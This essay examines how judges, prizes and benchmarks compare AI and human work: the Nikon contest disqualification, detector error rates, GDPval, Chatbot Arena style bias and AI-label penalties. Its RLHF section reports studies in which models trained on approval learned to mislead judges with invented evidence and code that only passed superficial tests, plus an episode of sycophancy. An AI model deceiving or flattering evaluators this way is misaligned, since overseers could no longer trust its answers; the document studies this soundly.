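Nikon's Small World in Motion contest is for videos taken through a microscope. The caption for the 2026 winner, by the optical engineer Ning Xu, described abnormal movement of cilia, the tiny hairs that line the airways, in a child with a rare disease called primary ciliary dyskinesia. Nikon disqualified the video on 9 October, about three weeks after announcing the prize.

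Specialists had spotted problems with the biology. Mill, Manion and colleagues (2026), in *Open letter to Nikon Small World in Motion*, explain that real airway cilia are about 6 to 7 micrometres long and the cells' nuclei about 8 to 10, so the cilia should be slightly shorter than the nuclei. In the video they looked ten times longer. The cells were also the wrong shape. TechSpot's *Nikon photography contest winner loses title* (2026) adds that structures seemed to "pop in and out of existence", and that a PhD student reported an AI watermark in the source image. Such a watermark can show that somebody ran an image through an AI tool, but not how much of the image the tool generated.

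Xu said he had used AI only to make features of his greyscale recording easier to see, not to generate the cilia or their movement. *Nikon Disqualifies Winning Video Over AI Use After Weeks of Controversy* (Khedkar, 2026) reports that Nikon at first accepted this as permitted enhancement. Nikon Small World then reviewed the video and supporting materials again, consulted judges, and ruled that the video had broken the contest's rules on generative AI. It said the ruling was not a judgment of Xu's intent or scientific work.

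Every microscopist processes images, and false colour is normal in this contest. Mill and colleagues therefore draw the line between transforming what a microscope recorded and generating something it did not record. The obvious way to check which had happened would be to examine the original greyscale recording, but it was still not public three weeks after the announcement.

Knowing the subject mattered far more here than it seems to with prose. Robert Hirst, who has diagnosed PCD for 20 years, told Khedkar he saw immediately that the cilia "look nothing like those from PCD patients". A judge with a good eye for images but no experience of diseased airways could easily have missed the difference.

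These disputes were easier to resolve than the literary ones because a photograph or scientific video is supposed to match something in the world. Vests should have real writing on them, and cilia have a known length. A short story can use odd language and describe people who never existed, so an error in it rarely shows who wrote it. The picture cases also don't show how often juries are fooled. We know about these images because somebody noticed mistakes in them, and a generated picture without such mistakes might still be in a winners' gallery.

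### The rules prizes use now

For 2027, the Caine Prize will require an AI declaration for every story publishers submit and another from every shortlisted writer. It will also give judges guidance on raising concerns and publish a process for reviewing them. The Commonwealth prize already asks entrants to confirm that the work is their own. Farook (2026) says in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that the organisers "must operate on the principle of trust" until a reliable way to detect AI exists.

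Signing a declaration is little trouble for honest writers, but a dishonest writer can sign one too, and whoever would otherwise have won then misses the prize. Nguyen Nam Nhat's video of a roundworm, for example, received Nikon's first prize only after the original winner was disqualified. When the rules are vague, even an honest entrant may declare that a tool is allowed and learn later that it wasn't. Nikon itself changed its mind about the video it disqualified.

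Japan's Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award accepts stories made with AI. According to Yu, its organisers counted 491 of the 2,107 entries for the 2026 award (23%) as partly AI-made, and said that three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. If each winner had a 23% chance of having used AI, the probability that three or more did would be about 4%. AI may have helped them win, but more experienced writers may also have been more likely to use it, and the share of entries that used AI could have been higher in the general division than in the whole contest.

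The label covers very different amounts of help. For the top winner, *Genome Tower*, AI apparently supplied only the name of a fictional disease. For another winner, *Erinnerung*, ChatGPT produced initial material that the author extensively rewrote. When a prize openly accepts AI-assisted work, nobody has to be accused of breaking a ban, but the public may give one author too little credit and another too much. Even a candid author may struggle to say how much AI contributed. Rie Kudan, who won Japan's Akutagawa Prize, first guessed that about 5% of her novel involved ChatGPT, then revised that to about one page in 143, or 0.7%. Writers who work without AI are also at a disadvantage because they compete with people who can try out far more ideas. One earlier Hoshi winner made 101 stories in three weeks.

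**Detector screening.** Johnston (2026) reports in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* that editors are increasingly using detectors on submissions, and that some writers say they have been falsely accused. A false positive harms the innocent writer, and a miss harms the other entrants. In 2024, a poetry competition for migrant workers in Singapore recalled its list of eight winners after the organisers, relying partly on two online detectors, said that AI had generated three of the poems. The recall also affected the five winners they had not accused.

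**Process evidence.** Drafts and interviews are the fairest basis for deciding a dispute about one author. As with coursework, though, honest writers who keep few records are at a disadvantage, and a cheat can fake drafts. The evidence can also be ambiguous, because a marker in a file can't always show whether a writer used AI for research or to write the text. Yu reports that the Canadian publisher Boréal dropped the novelist Thélyson Orélien in October after an outside review reportedly found AI markers in the metadata of working documents. The publisher said it did not know how much AI he had used. Orélien says he used AI for research and denies that a machine wrote any of the sentences.

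The timing of such evidence also matters. Nazir and Kundizeza had to produce theirs after the allegations were public. Park's contest asked everyone to document their process when they entered, so nobody had to do it under suspicion. The new Prix Pascal, a French prize for fiction written by AI, also requires prompts and an account of the process, but its entrants have to show that AI did the writing.

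### Screening 5,000 entries

Suppose a prize that bans AI receives 5,000 stories, 5% of them written by AI. The organisers run every story through a detector that catches 90% of AI stories and wrongly flags 1% of human ones.

The detector flags 225 of the 250 AI stories and about 48 of the 4,750 human stories, so roughly one in six flagged stories is by a person. If the organisers reject every flagged story, they wrongly exclude about 48 writers and leave 25 AI stories in the contest.

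The result depends heavily on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | AI stories flagged | Human stories flagged | Human share of flagged stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 225 | 0 or 1 | About 0.2% |
| 1% | 225 | 48 | 17% |
| 4% | 225 | 190 | 46% |

In tests, the best detectors have come close to the rates in the top row, and one commercial detector was near those in the bottom row. But rates measured on other kinds of writing may not hold for literary fiction. The proportion of flags that are wrong also depends on how many entries are by AI. If 1% of the stories were by AI, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag 45 AI stories and about 50 human ones, so more than half of the flagged stories would be by humans.

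An average false positive rate can also hide large differences between groups of writers. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,750 human writers use a variety of English that the detector handles badly, and it wrongly flags 4% of their stories but only 0.2% of everyone else's. It would flag 40 stories from the first group and about eight from the rest. The overall rate would still be 1%, but about a fifth of the writers would receive 84% of the false accusations. The same group would probably receive most of them the following year too, because its members would still write in the same variety of English.

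## What do experts measure when they choose between AI and professional work?

Prize juries compare entries with one another. Similarly, AI developers run preference tests, in which experts choose between a model's work and a professional's, to find out how close the model is to doing the job.

### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which experts choose between AI and professional work. OpenAI built it from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and software development. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own deliverable, such as a document, spreadsheet or slide deck.

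Human experts graded the models on a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. The professionals had needed almost seven hours per task on average. For each comparison, another expert in the same occupation received the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes when the grader was new to the task.

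Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The 95% margin of error could be anywhere from about two percentage points, if the comparisons are independent, to almost seven, if the nine verdicts on each task tend to agree.

In 2025 the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Experts rated its deliverable as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

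That figure counts a tie as a full success for the model, so a score of 50% doesn't mean the two sides are equal. Suppose a model wins 40 out of 100 comparisons, ties 15 and loses 45. It scores 55%, but the professionals score 60% under the same rule. If the two sides were equally good and tied 15% of the time, each would score 57.5%.

### What 71% agreement means

Experts often disagreed about the same deliverable. To measure this, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value H of 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the expert preferred the professional's. For two experts,

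agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

A tie counts as half agreement with a win or a loss. Average agreement was 71%. Two people choosing at random would average 50% if they could pick only a win or a loss, and 56% if they could also pick a tie.

Suppose there are no ties and a model wins exactly half its comparisons. It is tempting to conclude that its work is interchangeable with a professional's, but experts who saw no difference would agree only half the time. Agreement of 71% is compatible with at least two other situations:

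- On every task, 82% of experts prefer the same deliverable. It is the model's on half the tasks and the professional's on the other half.
- On 42% of tasks, all experts agree, and they favour the model on half of these. On the remaining 58%, their choices are no better than coin tosses.

In both cases, the model does clearly worse on many tasks. Someone deciding what to delegate would need to know which tasks those are, and can't tell from the win rate alone.

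The 71% agreement rate is an average across models. Experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. They probably agreed less about a model that wins about half the time, so its work may be closer to interchangeable with a professional's than this calculation suggests.

Disagreement among experts pulls win rates towards 50%. If a model's deliverable is better on 30% of tasks, and 82% of experts prefer the better deliverable on each task, the model's win rate will be about 37%.

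In a win rate, a narrow loss also counts the same as a disastrous one. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In about 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. In roughly 29%, the expert called it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% where the expert called it catastrophic. The catastrophic category covered errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar".

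### Clues to the author

The evaluation was not fully blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change style or content, and they acknowledge that experts may still have been able to guess a deliverable's source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

We don't know how often experts recognised the AI's work, or whether doing so changed their choices. An expert who distrusts AI might mark down a deliverable that looks machine-made, and one who admires a particular model might favour work that looks like that model's. A competitor's model beat OpenAI's own, which is some reassurance that experts did not simply favour the company running the test.

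Presentation clearly mattered to the experts. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude still won more often overall. GPT-5's losses were mainly due to formatting. A prompt telling it to check its work thoroughly, above all the layout, raised its win rate by about five percentage points.

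Experts can have good reason to judge work on its presentation, since a client may be right to reject slides with text running off them. But anyone who reads a win rate as a measure of accuracy will misunderstand it. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* makes a related criticism, that graders may give different weight to accuracy, aesthetics and usability. If they do, two experts can disagree even when neither has missed anything.

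### Newer scores and their judges

Scores have risen substantially since 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

By July, the company was publishing a different kind of score. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives results on GDPval-AA, a version run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, as Elo ratings. Elo comes from chess and ranks players by their results against one another. On the standard scale, a player rated d points higher than an opponent has an expected score of

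1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 1,748 and GPT-5.5 1,494, so we would expect Sol's work to beat GPT-5.5's about 81% of the time. Claude Fable 5, at 1,760, was almost level with Sol. These ratings compare the models with each other, but don't measure how often any of them matches a professional. The table of professional tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, doesn't include GDPval.

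Neither the April nor the July table identifies the graders, and it matters whether they were people. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader from GPT-5 that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The automated grader agreed with the experts less when judging OpenAI's more capable models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

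In a more recent study, *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to compare five models' work with professionals' work on the 220 public tasks. They checked the judge against human experts on 32 comparisons, and it agreed on 23 (72%). With so few comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 84%.

In one comparison, the model GLM 5.2 matched or beat deliverables from AI-assisted experts only about half as often as it did those from experts working alone. Many professionals now use AI, so a win rate against unassisted experts may measure the model against a kind of competitor that is becoming less common.

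### Whole freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Human judges found the best agent's work at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of the projects, whereas experts judging GDPval that year rated the best model's work as good as a professional's or better almost half the time.

The gap has since narrowed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

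Length probably explains part of the difference. The freelance projects took people about 29 hours on average, roughly four times as long as a GDPval task. If a project had four separate parts, each with a 47.6% chance of being good enough, all four would be good enough only about 5% of the time (0.476⁴). If the chance per part rose to 84.9%, the whole project would succeed 52% of the time. Real projects don't divide so neatly, and a GDPval win doesn't mean a client would accept the work, but the calculation shows how a modest difference on short tasks can become a very large one on long projects. Within GDPval, win rates were also highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

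Completeness also matters more in a whole project. An architect's client who ordered a floor plan, a 3D model and a video can't use a package without the model, however attractive the rest is. Incomplete work and damaged files were common reasons for failure in the 2025 freelance test. GDPval tasks can fail this way too, and outputs from Gemini and Grok often lacked promised files, but most GDPval tasks required only one file.

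Judges also answer different questions in the two tests. GDPval experts choose the better deliverable, so they can prefer a flawed one if the other has worse flaws. In the freelance test, judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. If one essential element is wrong, the AI's work fails, even if the judge prefers the rest of it.

GDPval supplies information that people at work often have to find for themselves. Experts rated 89% of its instructions as well specified, and the tasks don't involve proprietary software or conversations with colleagues. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

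The right test depends on the purpose. GDPval is closer to asking an assistant for a well-defined document, while the freelance index is closer to hiring a contractor and paying on delivery.

### Trained writers and general readers

Judges can also disagree because they value different things. Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate the style of 50 acclaimed authors, and gave three AI models the same assignment. The writers then judged pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They never judged their own work.

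When the models had only a prompt and some examples to work from, the writers preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases. After the researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on each author's complete works, the writers preferred the AI text in 62% of cases. The 131 lay judges preferred the AI text in both conditions.

Lay judges mostly explained their choices in terms of flow, organisation and clarity. They often said that a text was easier to follow or had moved them, without analysing how it did so. The experts, who were trained writers, discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and whether these served the meaning of the piece.

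A companion paper, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), compared 28 trained readers with 516 college-educated general readers. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means readers favoured AI, and kappa measures how much they agreed beyond chance.

| Readers and question | Odds ratio, prompted AI | Odds ratio, fine-tuned AI | Kappa, prompted AI | Kappa, fine-tuned AI |
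|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Trained, better writing | 0.13 | 1.87 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| General, closer to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| General, better writing | 1.82 | 5.42 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. Each is the odds that readers choose an AI excerpt divided by the odds that they choose a human one. If readers choose AI with probability p, these odds are p/(1 − p) and (1 − p)/p, so the ratio is (p/(1 − p))². An odds ratio of 8.16 means that trained readers chose the fine-tuned AI for style 74% of the time. They chose it for writing quality 58% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 63%, so they did prefer it, but perhaps only slightly.

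General readers hardly agreed with one another about which excerpt was better, though as a group they leaned towards AI. Their votes can show what a large audience tends to like, but they are poor evidence that a particular excerpt is good, because another reader would often have chosen differently.

The trained readers agreed with one another much more, but agreement can come from a shared education as well as from good judgment. They had written the human texts themselves and had trained in similar writing programmes, which may have helped those texts. They still preferred the model's texts once it had been fine-tuned.

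The fine-tuned texts seem to have differed from the prompted ones partly because they lacked obvious AI habits. The detector Pangram identified 97% of the prompted texts as AI and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted texts, trained readers were less likely to choose those with high detector scores, and in a statistical analysis, stylistic features, particularly clichés, accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers did not penalise text that a detector could recognise.

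All the excerpts were under 450 words. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a short passage isolates the voice and quality that a writer must sustain in a longer work. That is reasonable, but a reader can't tell from one page whether a plot holds together or a character remains convincing. They also acknowledge that the models of the time could not write a coherent long narrative without human help. The result shows that experts can prefer AI's imitation of an author to a trained writer's for about a page, but not that they would prefer it for a whole novel.

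### When models learn to win approval

Developers use human preferences for training as well as for testing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, usually so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. If people reliably prefer correct answers, this makes the model more accurate. But people who don't notice an error will score a persuasive wrong answer as highly as a correct one.

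Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are correct. Judges approve 54 of the correct answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, so approval is 66%. After training, the model still gives 60 correct answers but explains its answers more convincingly, and judges approve 57 correct answers and 22 wrong ones. Approval has risen to 79% with no improvement in accuracy. The share of approved answers that are wrong has risen from 18% to 28%.

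In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers to questions about long passages and solutions to programming problems, with three to ten minutes for each. RLHF made the models better at convincing the judges but not at getting the answers right. The judges' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct, increased by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. The trained models sometimes defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the judges' simple tests.

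The models are old, and the judges were short of time. They would probably have caught more of the errors with more time, but people who rate AI answers for a living also work quickly. Rewarding the models for approval was enough to make them misleading, without anyone having to want that.

A similar problem affected a widely used product in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released the update. The company withdrew the update within days.

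AI judges showed the same weakness in the 2026 peer-review experiment by Baumann and colleagues, giving papers higher scores after a model rewrote them without changing the research. The experiment did not train a model on these scores, but a model trained on them would be rewarded for the same kind of rewriting.

### Length and formatting in public rankings

Public rankings use far more votes than a panel of professionals can provide. On Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, visitors type any question they like, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes. Visitors may know nothing about the subject of their question, and many vote within seconds or minutes.

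In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang estimated how much presentation influenced these votes. They added measures of style to the usual statistical model:

log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …

Here β is a model's strength, each d is the difference between the two answers in a feature such as length or number of headings, and each γ measures how much that difference affects the vote. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

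This adjustment can go too far. A longer answer may be better because it includes something useful, and lists can make instructions easier to follow. If strong models tend to write longer answers for good reasons, removing the effect of length also removes some of their real advantage. The adjusted ranking is best read alongside the original. If a model's position differs greatly between the two, its position depends heavily on its style.

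AI judges also favor longer answers. AlpacaEval ranks models by having GPT-4 compare their answers with those of a fixed reference model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that one model's win rate ranged from 22.9% when they asked it to be concise to 64.3% when they asked it to be detailed. After they adjusted for length, the range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%.

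Developers have an incentive to exploit such preferences. In April 2025, Meta announced that a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model had taken second place on Chatbot Arena. The votes were genuine, but they were for an experimental version tuned for conversation, which people could not download. The version Meta released to the public later ranked 32nd.

### What a win rate supports

A win rate describes the preferences of particular judges, on particular tasks, in the time they had. On well-specified computer tasks from 2025, experienced professionals who spent an hour or two on each comparison found Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as one particular colleague's in 47.6% of comparisons. Leaving out any of these conditions overstates the result, since judges with less time may miss more errors and a better colleague would win more often.

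Even this limited claim can be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a professional would need to let a model try a task, review the result and redo the work if it wasn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Professionals need 404 minutes on average to do a task alone and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. The model itself takes very little time, so trying it first saves time only if its win rate exceeds 109/404, or about 27%. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, so using it would have wasted time. GPT-5's was 39%, which makes the professional about 1.12 times as fast. GPT-5 produced the deliverable 90 times as fast as the professional, but reviewing and redoing the work removed nearly all of that advantage.

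The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises which deliverables are good enough. It also leaves out the cost of a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses, which Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge could be very high in some occupations.

OpenAI's economists have also compared GDPval scores with business use of AI across 19 kinds of department, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Use of leading models tended to grow faster where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval tasks, with a correlation of 0.34. With only 19 departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no relationship. Even if there is one, growing use would show that people find a model worth using, but someone would still have to check its work to learn whether it was correct.

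## Should judges be told which work is by AI?

OpenAI tried to hide from its GDPval graders which deliverables came from a model. The usual argument for blind evaluation is that two essays with the same words deserve the same mark when judged as essays. A judge who lowers the mark after learning that AI wrote one of them is responding to something other than the text. Blinding prevents this, and also prevents a judge who admires AI from marking its work too generously.

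The argument covers only claims about the work, not about its maker. How much blinding matters depends on the size of the label effect, which is the change in a judge's score caused by being told whether a work is by AI or by a human.

### Sixteen experiments on the AI label

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Between March 2023 and June 2024, participants read and rated a poem or a piece of prose. The researchers told some that an AI model had written it and others that a person had, but both groups read the same texts.

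The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. A trade-magazine summary, *The authenticity penalty*, adds that the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments and gives a Cohen's d of 0.24, a drop of about a quarter of a standard deviation. This effect is small but can matter near a cut-off. If ratings follow a bell curve and only the top 10% win a place, it cuts a typical work's chance from 10% to about 6%.

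The *Online Appendix* describes the researchers' many attempts to make the effect disappear. They compared first-person with third-person writing, poems with prose, and cheerful with gloomy subjects. Stories about aliens seemed to suffer a smaller penalty in one experiment, but not in the next. Asking readers to judge coherence instead of artistry made no difference, and neither did having them first read an article about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture increased the penalty in one experiment, but two repeats did not confirm this.

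Readers also gave lower ratings to writing described as a collaboration between a person and AI. In the last experiment, the researchers replaced ChatGPT's writing with five short stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022. Ratings fell by 0.39 points whether readers believed that AI had written the story or that a person had written it using AI.

Perceived authenticity accounted statistically for about nine-tenths of the penalty. But the same readers who judged the stories also rated their authenticity, and a reader who had already decided to dislike a story might have called it inauthentic for that reason.

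These experiments compared an AI label with a human label, so they can't show whether the AI label lowers scores or the human label raises them. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, a study of advertising and campaign material, attributes the difference mainly to higher scores for work labelled as human. If that is generally true, a contest that labelled only its human entries could distort the results as much as one that labelled only its AI entries.

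The effect also varies between art forms. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* reviews experiments in which listeners heard identical recordings. Listeners liked a human-sounding classical piece less when it was labelled AI-composed, but the same label did not consistently make them like electronic music less.

### Do experts react the same way?

Most of those participants were ordinary readers and listeners, but Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) tested people who knew the field. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, they showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code. They told some that another engineer had written it with AI assistance, and others that the engineer had written it without.

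In *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025), the AI label had no significant effect on ratings of the code, which averaged 7.02 in one group and 6.90 in the other. But the supposed author's competence rating fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale.

The engineers seem to have judged the work separately from its maker. Part of the drop in competence ratings may be reasonable, because good code is weaker evidence of ability if its author had help. But for identical code, the drop was 0.83 points when the author was a woman and 0.41 when the author was a man. Engineers who used AI assistance themselves showed no significant penalty, while those who didn't took off 0.90 points.

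Knowing the origin can also raise scores. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 readers with machine-learning expertise to rate research abstracts. Half the readers knew each abstract's origin. The others had to guess it and did no better than chance. The table shows average trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew the origin |
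|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by people, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Readers who knew the abstracts' origin trusted the AI ones about as much as uninformed readers did, but trusted the other two kinds more than uninformed readers did. This fits the idea that readers give human work a bonus, though with so few readers, some of the differences may be due to chance.

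Hiding the labels didn't make readers neutral either, because those who had to guess thought AI had probably been involved in all three kinds of abstract. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes earlier research on the "Replicant Effect", in which people distrust AI writing when they believe a collection mixes human and AI work.

Peer review is a good place to test this further, since authors increasingly have to say how they used AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* reports that no study has tested whether a disclosure statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. The paper tested six AI reviewers instead, by swapping the statements in 150 real conference submissions. Disclosing AI help with writing, coding or research made no significant difference. All six reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything, and three gave significantly lower ratings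 when it described AI as a research agent that had planned and run the experiments. In a simulated conference, those three penalties raised an accepted paper's risk of rejection by 8 to 18 percentage points, beyond the risk from reviewing it again.

### Twenty-one writers find out what they chose

In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, 28 trained writers judged imitations of famous authors without being told which were by AI. A few weeks later, 21 of them agreed to an hour-long interview. Each first received a spreadsheet of 15 pairs of excerpts, with the judges' reasons for their choices. In ten pairs, another judge had preferred AI's text to the interviewee's own. In the other five, the interviewee had preferred AI's text to a colleague's.

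Some writers questioned their own criteria. One said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had overlooked something more original. Another pointed out that AI can produce polished prose on the first attempt, while their own writing goes through many revisions. A third came to value writing as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", which AI takes away from the person who uses it.

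Others doubted themselves. One felt "pretty horrified" and had thought they were better at recognising AI writing. Another now doubted their grasp of language, and a third asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" One felt that "you want to always be picking the person", and was more disappointed by their own choices of AI text than by other people's.

The writers had some reason to lose confidence in their ability to spot AI, but less reason to doubt their taste. Preferring an AI passage is a mistake only if the passage was worse. The spreadsheets also included only pairs in which the AI passage had won. When the models had only a prompt and examples, the same writers had mostly preferred the human text, so a complete record would have made their judgment look better. The interviewer asked directly whether the discovery had affected their confidence, which may have encouraged some of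 the doubts.

### Changing a criterion afterwards

The writer who regretted rewarding readability may have found a real fault in their judging, or may have been looking for a reason to reverse an embarrassing choice. If the writer now values originality more, they should also mark down some human passages that won by being easy to read. If they mark down only AI passages, they are rationalising.

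*Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) found this kind of rationalisation. Evaluators praised or criticised the same features of a text depending on who they thought had written it. The bias towards work they thought was human was 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among AI models, so replacing human judges with AI wouldn't remove it.

Suppose a writer who is judging passages learns which ones are by AI, then changes their mind and calls those passages less original. An organiser could test this new criterion by asking other judges, who don't know which passages are by AI, to rate originality. If they also find the AI passages less original, the writer was right to change their mind.

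Some criteria, such as lived experience in a memoir, can't pass that test because they concern how somebody made the work. The writer who valued writing as a way of thinking had a serious point, but it concerns what writing does for the writer and doesn't make the excerpts worse. A panel that cares about effort or experience should say so before the judging starts. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether its members already held that view or adopted it after they saw who had won.

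### When origin is evidence

Even an unprejudiced judge may do better by knowing whether the work is by AI. Suppose a research funder has records of 200 projects. Experts scored every proposal blind, out of ten, and the funder later scored the results, also out of ten, with tests that didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

| Blind score | Origin | Projects | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Human | 60 | 6.0 |
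| 6 | AI | 40 | 4.5 |
| 8 | Human | 40 | 7.5 |
| 8 | AI | 60 | 5.5 |

If we ignore origin, proposals that scored 8 had an average result of 6.3 and those that scored 6 had an average of 5.4, so the funder should choose an 8 over a 6. But human proposals that scored 6 did better than AI proposals that scored 8. In general, origin adds nothing to our prediction of the average result only if, at every score s,

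E[result | score = s, AI] = E[result | score = s, human]

where E means the average among works that fit the description. Here the two sides differ by 1.5 points at a score of 6 and by 2 points at a score of 8. The Stanford study of research ideas suggests that such gaps can be real, since AI ideas lost more of their early scores when researchers carried them out.

If the funder has to choose today between a human proposal scored 6 and an AI proposal scored 8, and can't check anything else, the evidence is strong enough that it should choose the human one. If results have a standard deviation of two points, the 95% margin of error on the two-point gap is about 0.8.

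The same decision would be prejudice if the funder had no such records and just felt that AI proposals were risky. The funder also could not justify applying these figures to poems or to a much newer model. Results scored by people who knew which work was by AI would not be reliable either, because the label effect alone might have produced the gap. A funder who is willing to mark AI work down must also mark it up if the records show that it does better than its scores.

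Finding the cause of the gap may make the penalty unnecessary. Suppose 24 of the 60 AI proposals that scored 8 relied on datasets that don't exist, and their results averaged 2.5. The other 36 then averaged 7.5, the same as the human proposals with that score, none of which had this fault. Once the funder has checked that the datasets exist, knowing whether a proposal came from an AI or a human no longer helps predict its result at that score. Continuing to mark down all AI proposals would unfairly lower the scores of the 36 sound ones.

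### Score first, then reveal

We can combine the two approaches by telling judges the origin of the work only after they have scored it blind and the organiser has stored the scores. The judges then look for faults known to be common in work from that source, such as invented references or results that contradict the experiment's own records. They may change a score, but they have to write down why, and the organiser keeps the original score.

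If a judge lowers a paper's score from 7 to 4 because its main experiment never took place, others can check that reason. The complaint that a paper "lacks sincerity" is much less convincing when the judge had no objection to the same sentences before learning that an AI wrote them.

Judges should run cheap checks, such as whether the references exist, on every work before they learn which ones are by AI. People also invent references, and judges who check only AI papers will miss the invented references in human papers. Knowing which work is by AI is more useful for deciding which works should get expensive checks, such as rerunning an experiment.

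The stored scores also let an organiser estimate how much the label affects the panel's scores. If, among works in which nobody found a fault, the AI works lose 0.4 points on average after the reveal and the human works lose none, the label probably caused most of the difference.

The closest existing test used ordinary readers. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers submitted ratings of a text's author, learned that the author had used AI, and then rated the author again. Across 990 evaluations, readers generally rated the author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable after the disclosure. Ratings fell most for social and personal messages, and fell less among readers who knew more about AI. Recording a first score therefore doesn't stop the label from affecting the second, but it does show how much the score changed. Some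 of that change may have been justified, because these readers were judging the author, and someone who lets AI write a personal message has probably put less of themselves into it.

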